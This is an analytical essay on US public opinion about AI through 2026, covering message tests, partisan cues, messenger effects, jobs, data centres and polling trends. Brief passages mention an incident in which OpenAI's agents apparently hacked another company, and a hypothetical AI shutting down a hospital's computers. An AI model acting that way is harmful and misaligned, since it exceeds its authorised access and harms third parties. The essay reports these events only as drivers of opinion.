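ITIF accuses Blue Rose of choosing the figure that suited its argument, but ITIF did the same. Both could do this with real figures because the same public gives very different answers depending on the question.

Sponsors influence message tests most when they decide what to test. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 Americans. An advisory group that included the project's partners commented on candidate messages before testing. The partners wanted messages that groups working on AI for the public interest could use. That is sensible for a campaign, but the test could only identify the best message among those the partners were willing to send. Wilson's pilot study likewise tested only texts meant to raise concern.

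The result depends just as much on which pro-AI message the safety message is tested against. Engagious tested its safety script against an optimistic script about AI and reports that the optimistic one contained many weak arguments. Participants doubted its claims about health, food and the economy. A script written by someone who believed in AI's benefits might have done better. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* used real quotations instead and concluded that lavish praise of AI has limited appeal. Even so, 38% of American voters agreed with Sam Altman's statement that AI will bring enormous gains through scientific progress, and 18% disagreed.

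Results can also lose their context when advocates repeat them. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites Blue Rose's 58% as the share of voters who think helping displaced workers should be the government's top priority, but respondents had only said that it mattered more than one unattractive alternative. Blue Rose makes a similar mistake in the closing summary of its climate slides, where it reports that nearly seven in ten people expect AI's rise to be mostly harmful, although the question was about AI becoming more intelligent than humans.

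A sponsor can also decide which polls to release. In October 2026, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together gave Axios polls it had commissioned in four competitive House districts. They showed that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. Curi (2026) reports in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that the group then planned $4 million of advertisements attacking Republicans who had voted for a bill that would have blocked state AI regulation. The polls may be accurate, but the group would have had little reason to share them if they had shown a Republican advantage.

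This suspicion applies less to Trippenbach and his colleagues, who worry about catastrophe and had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last. Still, a test would be more convincing than any of these studies if rival groups each wrote their own best messages and an independent researcher published every score.

### Personal, present or familiar

Campaigners who recommend "concrete" messages may mean messages about harms that affect the listener, that are already happening, or that the listener has heard of before. A chatbot harming a child can fit all three descriptions, while in October 2025 extinction usually fit none. Comparing messages about these two harms therefore cannot show which difference affects persuasion.

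The evidence that messages must be personal is weak. In the MaxDiff test, people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though most of these parents have probably retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. They were presumably thinking of others, as many people do when they worry about AI and employment. Personalised stories had a clearly larger effect on policy views than expert accounts in only one of Ashkinaze and colleagues' two experiments.

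There is more support for the idea that a harm persuades better if it is already happening, or if something like it has happened before. The Hugging Face incident did not affect Engagious' participants personally, and most had never heard of it, yet it seemed to make future dangers believable. Social Change Lab's trial also linked action to harm that is happening now. But changing the date of a forecast from 2060 to 2026 had little effect in Menon and Zhang's experiment. These results are compatible if people respond to proof that a harm can happen, which an earlier date does not provide.

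Extinction may have scored low partly because the idea was unfamiliar, and later events have made that explanation easier to test. In September 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could end humanity, and Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had publicly put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%. Repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction had risen in the ranking. A rise would be hard to attribute to familiarity alone, because the Hugging Face incident happened in the same period and may have made the danger seem more real as well as more familiar.

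Researchers could describe a single harm, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital's computers, and randomly vary three details: whether the hospital is in the respondent's region, whether the shutdown has happened or is forecast, and whether the news has covered it widely. With 500 people reading each of the eight versions, they could measure the effect of each detail separately by comparing 2,000 people with 2,000 others, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. A control group that read nothing would show whether any version changed people's beliefs.

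## How party leaders and other messengers shape views of AI

A warning that AI could shut down a hospital may affect a Republican voter differently depending on whether it comes from Donald Trump, a Democratic senator or an engineer. In early 2023 the difference would probably have been small, because few politicians had taken a clear position and Democrats and Republicans in Margalit and Raviv's experiment held similar views on using AI in government. The press already showed signs of division, though. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023) analysed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones.

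By the spring of 2026 the division had reached the public. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Among Democrats, 35% said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. These figures don't support the Washington Times (2026) report that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies.

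Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the government use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Republicans may have cooled on Anthropic because Trump opposed it, or people in both parties may have approved of the refusal. The poll had not included Anthropic before, so no earlier score can help decide between these explanations.

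Pew Research Center surveys show a similar change in confidence. The table, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives the percentage of each party's supporters who have little or no confidence in the government or in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, Feb 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
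| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The share of all adults with little confidence in companies was 59% in both years, but the party gap grew from 1 point to 12.

People's answers about government probably reflect their views of the president as much as their views of AI. Joe Biden was in office in 2024 and Trump in 2026, and each party's supporters had more confidence when their own party held the presidency. A Democrat can doubt that Trump's officials would regulate AI well and still want more regulation, as most Democrats do.

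The parties have also begun to differ on the risk to jobs. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used Gallup's panel of American employees and found no statistically significant party difference in perceived job risk through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. Democrats were also more likely to use AI frequently at work (30.1% against 25%), but that difference became statistically insignificant once the researchers adjusted for education and reversed once they also adjusted for occupation and industry. The gap in perceived job risk did not disappear in the same way, but it appeared in only one quarter and could still turn out to be a blip.

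### Where the parties still agree

Most supporters of both parties want more AI regulation. In October 2026, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents did, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Overall support had risen six points since December 2025, to 66%. Independents were the least supportive, which suggests that opinion on regulation doesn't simply run from left to right.

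Democrats and Republicans agree less about AI when a question names Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. But 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 4% of Democrats. Another 42% of Republicans were unsure, although nearly all of them had an opinion of his presidency. When asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. Many Republicans therefore disagreed with his priorities without realising it, or did not know what they were.

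The parties also divide over AI when it touches an older dispute. In a May survey of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Competition with China has a similar effect. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September poll for Politico in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise a lead over other countries.

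Whether voters choose regulating AI over staying ahead of China may depend partly on how the question is worded. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. "Stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than slowing down.

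Republican voters have also heard their own politicians disagree about regulating AI. In 2025, Trump's tax and spending bill originally included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 50% of Republicans opposed the ban and 31% supported it. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, recounts that seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them.

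Voters don't have a settled view of which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll, released on 15 September, that had Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, far more agreement than on other issues.

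### How a party cue works

Few voters will read an AI bill. A voter who generally trusts her party can save time by assuming she would like the bills it supports. Political scientists call this shortcut a heuristic. If people use party cues this way, the cues should matter most when people know little about a policy or cannot easily tell whether it is left-wing or right-wing.

Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that party cues had less influence on a policy with an obvious ideological direction than on an ambiguous one. Democrats supported either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one they heard their party supported. They stopped following their party's position once the researchers explained that a sales tax is regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer people.

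Regulation of AI looks more like the ambiguous case, because a conservative could oppose it as government interference or support it to protect children and workers. People also know little about the technology. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction.

Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to test whether policy information, effortful thinking, or both would weaken the influence of party cues. They found that information weakened it but thinking harder did not. A leaflet explaining what an AI bill would do should therefore make voters less dependent on their party than advice to think for themselves would. The NOMIS Foundation, summarizing the study, adds that the strength of the effect varied by issue and cautions that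 some people may read policy details only to work out which side their own group would be on.

Experiments usually find that party cues have moderate effects. One study of 48 policy issues found that people were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree with their party's position after learning what it was. The effect was only about 3 points on issues where most people already knew where the parties stood.

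Real news articles contain more policy information and vaguer party cues than the short texts in most experiments. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, therefore sampled 70 news articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with the parties' positions and one without. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinions about the proposals. This fits the findings on information, because an article that explains a proposal gives readers more than the parties' positions to judge it by.

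Skytte's result is the best guide to the effect of one news story, but it is less informative about the effect of a president repeating the same position for two years. The experiment would also understate the total influence of party cues if readers already knew the parties' positions. A reader who is sure that Democrats support a proposal has in effect received the cue even when the article doesn't name the party.

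### When the voter's own job is at stake

Party cues might matter less to people whose own livelihoods are at risk. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *Party over Pocketbook*, tested this in Denmark in spring 2018, during a pay dispute in which local government employers had announced a lockout of 250,000 public employees. The chairmanship of the employers' organisation happened to be passing from a mayor of the centre-right Liberals to a Social Democratic mayor, so the researchers could truthfully name either party as siding with the employers.

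A survey asked 1,628 public employees four questions about a dispute between unions and employers, and 58% of them expected the outcome to affect them financially. The questions either named no party or said that the Social Democrats or the Liberals were on the employers' side. On an index from 0 to 1, Social Democratic voters' support for the unions was 0.80 when no party was named, 0.72 when their own party was named and 0.84 when the Liberals were named. The effect on Liberal voters was smaller (0.70 to 0.66) and not statistically significant.

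Most of the change came from Social Democrats whose firm support for the unions weakened, and hardly any moved to the employers' side. Among those who read that the Liberals backed the employers, 32% gave the unions consistently strong support, compared with 9% of those who read that the Social Democrats backed the employers.

A Republican paralegal who fears that AI will take her job might respond similarly to Trump's opposition to state AI laws, accepting weaker rules while still wanting some. But the Danish workers had a union, heavy news coverage and a specific pay claim. Most people who worry about AI have none of these, so party cues may more easily outweigh their self-interest.

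Suspicion about a party's motives can also weaken its influence. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. Critics of Trump's AI policy already raise this kind of suspicion. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, for example, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe his executive order against state AI laws as support for industry lobbyists.

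### The missing experiment on AI

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers told a random subset of participants where a party or president stands on AI and reported how their views changed, though several studies come close.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied the content and source of media messages about racial bias, automation and language models. Their summary gives no results. In a December 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), pollsters told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Because all 747 heard Trump's name, the poll cannot show whether it made a difference.

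The Institute for Family Studies ran an experiment that randomly varied the party and AI policy of a hypothetical congressional candidate. It measured how the policy affected support for the candidate, so it did not test whether party cues change support for the policy. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. In the states that Trump won most heavily, Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws lost support among voters of both parties.

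The researchers asked people whether a candidate's stance would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Graham and Coppock found this kind of question unreliable. Random assignment makes the comparison between stances fair, but the size of the effects people report is a poor guide to how many votes would change.

Battiston and colleagues wrote an optimistic and a pessimistic statement about AI for a fictitious politician, without naming a party. Each statement had more effect on people who had held the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together. This suggests that political speeches about AI do not divide people by themselves, though the same words might do so with a party label.

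The registered study *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) asks some participants to reflect on their economic group and others on their cultural group before they answer questions about AI policy. It does not mention the parties' positions. With 600 to 800 participants, it can reliably detect a difference between how the two kinds of group respond only if it is at least around half a standard deviation, far larger than most effects on AI opinion.

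Because Republicans disagree, researchers could easily run a direct test without deceiving anyone. They could tell one group of Republicans that Trump wants to stop states regulating AI, another that 17 Republican governors opposed such a ban, and a control group neither. If 61% of the control group wanted more regulation, detecting an 8-point fall would take about 600 people per group, and detecting a 3-point fall would take about 4,200. The effect might be closer to 8 points than to 3, because so many Republicans did not know Trump's priorities in September.

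### Separating the speaker from the statement

Religious leaders, scientists, executives and chatbots also send messages about AI. The Institute for Family Studies survey of nearly 6,200 Americans tested quotations from five public figures. The table gives the percentage of American voters who agreed with each.

| Source of the quotation | What it said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
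| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The researchers removed the names, so respondents were judging only the quotations, and the results do not show that Americans listen to the Pope more than to technology investors. The Pope's quotation was also easier to accept, since few people oppose moral discernment, while Andreessen's also called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created.

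To measure how much the Pope's name adds to agreement with a quotation, researchers need to show the quotation with his name to one random group and without it to another. If 66% agreed when they saw his name and 60% when they did not, the name would have added 6 points. Showing everyone the names would not have separated people who agreed out of respect for the speaker from those who would have agreed whoever had said it. Even with two groups, people may agree with a sentence without having changed their minds.

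Comparing two leaders is harder because they rarely say the same thing. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, addressed this problem in an experiment on immigration. Participants heard speeches for and against immigration from both Barack Obama and Trump, either in the president's own recording or in an actor's. The difference in effect between the two recordings shows the president's own influence. The same method would work with Hawley's speeches on AI.

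Brodeur and colleagues separately varied the content and the source of messages about AI and the environment. Some participants read a text from a scientist, and others read one from a journalist reporting scientists' findings. The content changed beliefs, but the source made almost no difference. On a 200-point scale of beliefs about AI's environmental impact, the positive text raised the average by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively.

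The result is less clear for policy. The scientist's negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points, and the two versions of that text combined raised it by 5.4, so the journalist's version must have raised it by only about 3. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way on the difference between the two versions, so the experiment could have missed a messenger effect as large as the effect of the message. The researchers found a significant messenger effect on only one of many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance.

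The two sources were also very similar. Both passed on scientific findings and neither represented a party, so the result cannot show what would happen if the same text came from Trump or a Democratic leader.

A source loses some influence when it seems to favour the other party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment, run from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026, in which ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 people on economic policy. Some first read a warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. One version of the warning also described Altman's political donations and showed a photograph of him with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The warnings cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

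Surveys of whom people trust to regulate AI are less useful here, because trusting someone to write rules is different from changing one's mind when they speak. In the Navigator Research poll, which let people choose up to three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, independent experts came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). Still, the low figure for companies fits the Engagious dial tests, in which warnings of catastrophe from AI executives did not move conservatives.

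### Whether people are becoming harder to persuade

In 2023, sceptical participants in a study by Margalit and Raviv responded to positive comments about AI, but the researchers warned that people might become less open to evidence once AI was a party issue. Later work suggests that it is becoming one. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, points to an emerging party divide, and PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes voters as already sorting themselves into opposing camps.

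Supporters of different parties can move further apart in their views of AI without becoming less responsive to evidence. Suppose an argument for AI testing raises support by 5 points in both parties, while cues from party leaders raise it by 3 points among Democrats and lower it by 3 among Republicans. Support then rises by 8 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. The gap between them widens by 6 points, although the argument worked equally well on both.

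An experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand suggests that people combine arguments with cues from party leaders. According to MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, the researchers asked more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters about 5 of 24 policy issues each in September 2021. Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither. Some Trump voters, for example, read that waterboarding rarely yields reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed it.

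Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that learning their party leader's position moved people towards it. An argument against that position moved them away from it by a similar amount whether or not they knew where their leader stood. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) independently reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results.

The issues included the death penalty, tariffs on China and border restrictions, which have divided the parties for much longer than AI has. If arguments still work on those subjects, party conflict alone should not stop them working on AI. The ChatGPT experiment is compatible with this, because its warnings cast doubt on the source of the argument. Knowing that Trump disagrees with an argument gives a Republican less reason to think it dishonest than reading that its source is biased against Republicans.

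People in an experiment see one cue and one argument, but in ordinary life a Republican may hear Trump's view of AI every week and read a careful argument against it once a year. Repetition could therefore make cues dominate opinion, even if people considered every argument fairly.

Legislators may also stop cooperating across party lines before voters stop listening to the other party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI bills passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early bills won support from both parties partly because the parties had no established positions on AI and legislators deferred to academics. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to existing party disputes, lobbying became more organised and legislators proposed stronger rules. Fewer than 2% of the offices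 they contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are the better evidence.

So far, Trump's position has not turned most Republican voters against regulating AI. Rothschild described his approach in September 2026 as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reported that he had raged online against AI "doomers". About three weeks later, 61% of Republicans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation. That was 13 points lower than among Democrats, so the figure might have been higher without him. If so, he influenced his voters much as the Danish Social Democrats did theirs, softening their demands without reversing them.

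## Why American concern about AI rose between 2023 and 2026

Experiments can show how an article or half an hour with ChatGPT affects a few thousand people, but they can't show why opinion changed across a whole country, because there is no control group. Researchers can usually do no more than compare the dates when opinion changed with the dates of events that might have changed it.

### Where opinion stood in autumn 2026

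By September 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, taken from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults completed on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one (*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

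Pew Research Center's latest survey, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

The level of concern that surveys find depends heavily on the wording of the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random rather than letting anyone sign up. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the gap varied widely. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% good. Among people who took a side, that makes 62% negative, compared with 85% in Pew's survey. Pew offers a middle answer, and Quinnipiac's figures suggest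 that many who choose it lean towards optimism. Pew also asks about concern and excitement rather than harm and good, and someone can be more concerned than excited about a technology and still expect to gain from it.

Comparing results from different pollsters can suggest a trend where there is none. Fox News found in January 2026 that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 65% at the start of June, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. The figures appear to rise in the spring and then level off, but differences between pollsters can easily be that large.

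People can also be concerned about human survival without thinking AI is the most likely threat to it. When YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction, only 9–16% put robots or AI among their top three, while 53–65% included nuclear war.

### Which measures rose

Concern about AI did not rise between 2023 and 2026 on Pew's best-known question. The share of Americans more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then stayed about level at 51%, 50% and 52% through 2026. Pew's 2021 figure of 37% is not directly comparable because it comes from a slightly different question, about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

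Answers to other repeated questions did change after 2023. The table compares Pew's question with these, including the job forecasts Gallup collects each year and two questions from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

| Share of US adults who | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | 0 |
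| Expect AI to mean fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| Expect AI to reduce US jobs over 10 years | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) | +9 |
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | Annenberg | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | −3, not significant |
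| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | +12 |
| Think AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3, within the margin of error |

Americans became more pessimistic about jobs and their own daily lives, and much more opposed to data centres, but their overall balance of concern and excitement hardly changed. One reason may be that people who said they were equally concerned and excited in 2023 could become much more worried without changing their answer, whereas Quinnipiac's question makes them choose a side. Quinnipiac's rise also came early. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports an 11-point increase between April 2025 and March 2026, after which the figure slipped from 55% to 53% by September.

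Concern also moved in opposite directions in two age groups, though Pew's overall figure stayed flat. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Each group is roughly a fifth to a quarter of all adults, so the changes nearly cancel out. A cause that affected everyone alike cannot explain both changes.

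### Wider use

AI use grew quickly over the same period. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Quinnipiac's harm figure rose by 11 points during a year that included those months, and its March release headlined both trends.

The available evidence suggests that personal use of AI reduced concern, if it had any effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after adjusting for party, age, education and other characteristics. But people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to try it, as the Danish panel showed, and the gap was not consistent across surveys.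 In Annenberg's detailed spring results, non-users (46%) and light users (47%) were about equally negative, though heavy users were again less so (34%).

Suppose use had the full effect that the summer figures imply, making light users 14 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact. If 13% of adults went from no use to light use, the national share with this expectation would fall by just under 2 points. Based on the spring figures, it would not fall at all. Wider use therefore explains little of the national trend in either direction. Use may have a different effect at work, where frequent users are more afraid for their jobs. Most people in the age group that became most worried use chatbots.

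Research!America offers a related explanation in a chart title, that Americans are growing more concerned as they learn more about AI. The share agreeing with a statement about AI's significant risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, but the chart doesn't measure what people learned. Annenberg asked people how much they had heard about AI and found that, after accounting for their use of AI, having heard more did not predict a more negative or more positive view.

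### Layoffs that employers blamed on AI

Technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts in May 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 123,000, two-thirds more than in the same months of 2025. The State of AI, which takes these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, also reports that AI was the reason employers cited most often for job cuts for the third month in a row.

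Even if AI caused all the technology job cuts, fewer than one in 2,000 American adults would have lost a job to it. Nearly everyone else only heard about these layoffs. Employers also have a motive to blame AI, because investors may prefer automation to weak sales as an explanation. Hartley and colleagues found no significant rise in layoffs in occupations exposed to AI. The layoffs could still have changed opinion, since people respond to economic news as well as to their own experience.

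The timing fits reasonably well. Gallup's job question stood at 75% before it dipped to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. Pulsenomics' *Is AI Weakening America's Animal Spirits?* reports on a question asked every November about whether new technology creates more jobs than it destroys. From 2019 to 2023, Americans thought it did. Their optimism weakened sharply in 2024 and became net pessimism in 2025, as reporters increasingly linked AI to layoffs and hiring freezes. But the decline started well before AI topped the list of employers' reasons for job cuts. AI systems were also improving, so the timing would also fit people judging the technology for themselves.

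Young adults' answers on jobs changed most. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and Pew found a rise from 61% to 73% over two years. Personal exposure might be the cause, because people this age are entering the labour market and some will have applied for junior posts that employers no longer fill. No pollster appears to have tested this, for example by comparing young people looking for work with others of the same age and education who were not.

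Comparing workplaces gives stronger evidence about causes. According to Columbia Business School's summary, the working paper *Employer and Employee Responses to Generative AI* reports that after ChatGPT's release, hiring fell and worries about job security emerged at companies highly exposed to generative AI. Employees there also came to view their chief executives less favourably. But a comparison of more and less exposed companies, like Hartley and colleagues' comparison of occupations, can't measure worry that spread through the news to every company at once, though a national poll would pick it up.

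### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, are the most visible way the technology affects people who have no interest in it. Niquette and Cook (2025) report in *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* that local resistance blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all the previous quarters since 2023 combined. That November, Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after promising to shield households from the cost of powering data centres. In Lordstown, Ohio, where a 78-year-old retiree told the council "I don't have the money to pay a bigger electric bill," the mayor thought the issue had decided four council elections.

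By 2026, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers, according to TechRadar. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to building them locally rose by 12 points in four months, and support fell from 21% to 14%.

Few opponents of data centres live near one, so living near one probably explains little of the backlash against AI. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 6,872 registered voters taken between 10 and 20 May by the consultancy Milltown Partners, only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. RCPmag (2026) adds that people's attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted their opposition better than whether they lived nearby. Milltown advises leading AI companies, which have an interest in portraying opponents as people with no direct stake, but Axios notes that Pew also found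 that living near a data centre made little difference.

The 8% figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for supporters. If 8% of supporters also knew of a data centre nearby, living near one would make no difference, but if only 2% did, people who live near data centres would be far more hostile than others. People also don't always know what is happening near them. Reach3 Insights, a market research firm, found that only about a third of residents knew of the data-centre debates under way in their communities.

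Distance is a poor measure of exposure, because a data centre may raise electricity bills for households many miles away. People care about price when a question quotes them one, but fewer raise it themselves. In a Politico poll reported by E&E News, support for a local data centre halved when people imagined paying $10 more a month. In the survey cited by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of job losses at 21%. Yet when Gallup asked opponents in April why they were opposed, half mentioned water, energy, land or other resources and only about a fifth mentioned bills or the cost of living, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, also puts community life ahead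 of power bills.

It is easier to see how the backlash spread through news. In January, Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* reported that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This is a correlation, and people who already dislike data centres may read more about them.

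Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points, but whatever caused the rise did not make people more worried about AI as a whole. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Concern about AI may instead have contributed to the opposition, as Milltown suggests, but it can't fully explain it. Heavy AI users were much less negative about AI than non-users but opposed local data centres almost as often (60% versus 64%), so many people apparently like AI but don't want a data centre nearby.

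A stronger study would ask the same question about AI in towns with and without a planned data centre, before and after the announcement. Suppose concern rises from 50% to 60% in towns with a project and from 48% to 54% elsewhere. The estimated effect is the 10-point rise minus the 6-point rise elsewhere, or 4 points. This assumes that concern would have risen equally in both groups without the projects, which is doubtful if developers pick towns with cheap land and welcoming councils. Comparing the chosen towns with those that developers nearly chose would make the assumption easier to defend.

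No published study appears to have done this for views of AI. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which analyses Reddit discussions of data centres, describes research on public opinion about data centres as limited. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* includes a randomised experiment, but it tests which local investments people would want from developers in return for their support.

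### Incidents and warnings in 2026

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, became public in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic researchers' warnings about extinction came in September. Major AI companies also called for slower development, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of those calls. The hack personally affected hardly anyone, so any effect these events had on opinion would have come from news of the incident and arguments from people at the top of the industry.

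The Reuters/Ipsos "new high" is weak evidence that the incident and the warnings raised concern. The series began only in March, and the rise from 36% to 39% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way if August's sample was of similar size. Quinnipiac polled before and after both the incident and the warnings, and the share expecting more harm than good fell by 2 points. With samples of about 1,400, a true rise of more than 3 points is unlikely.

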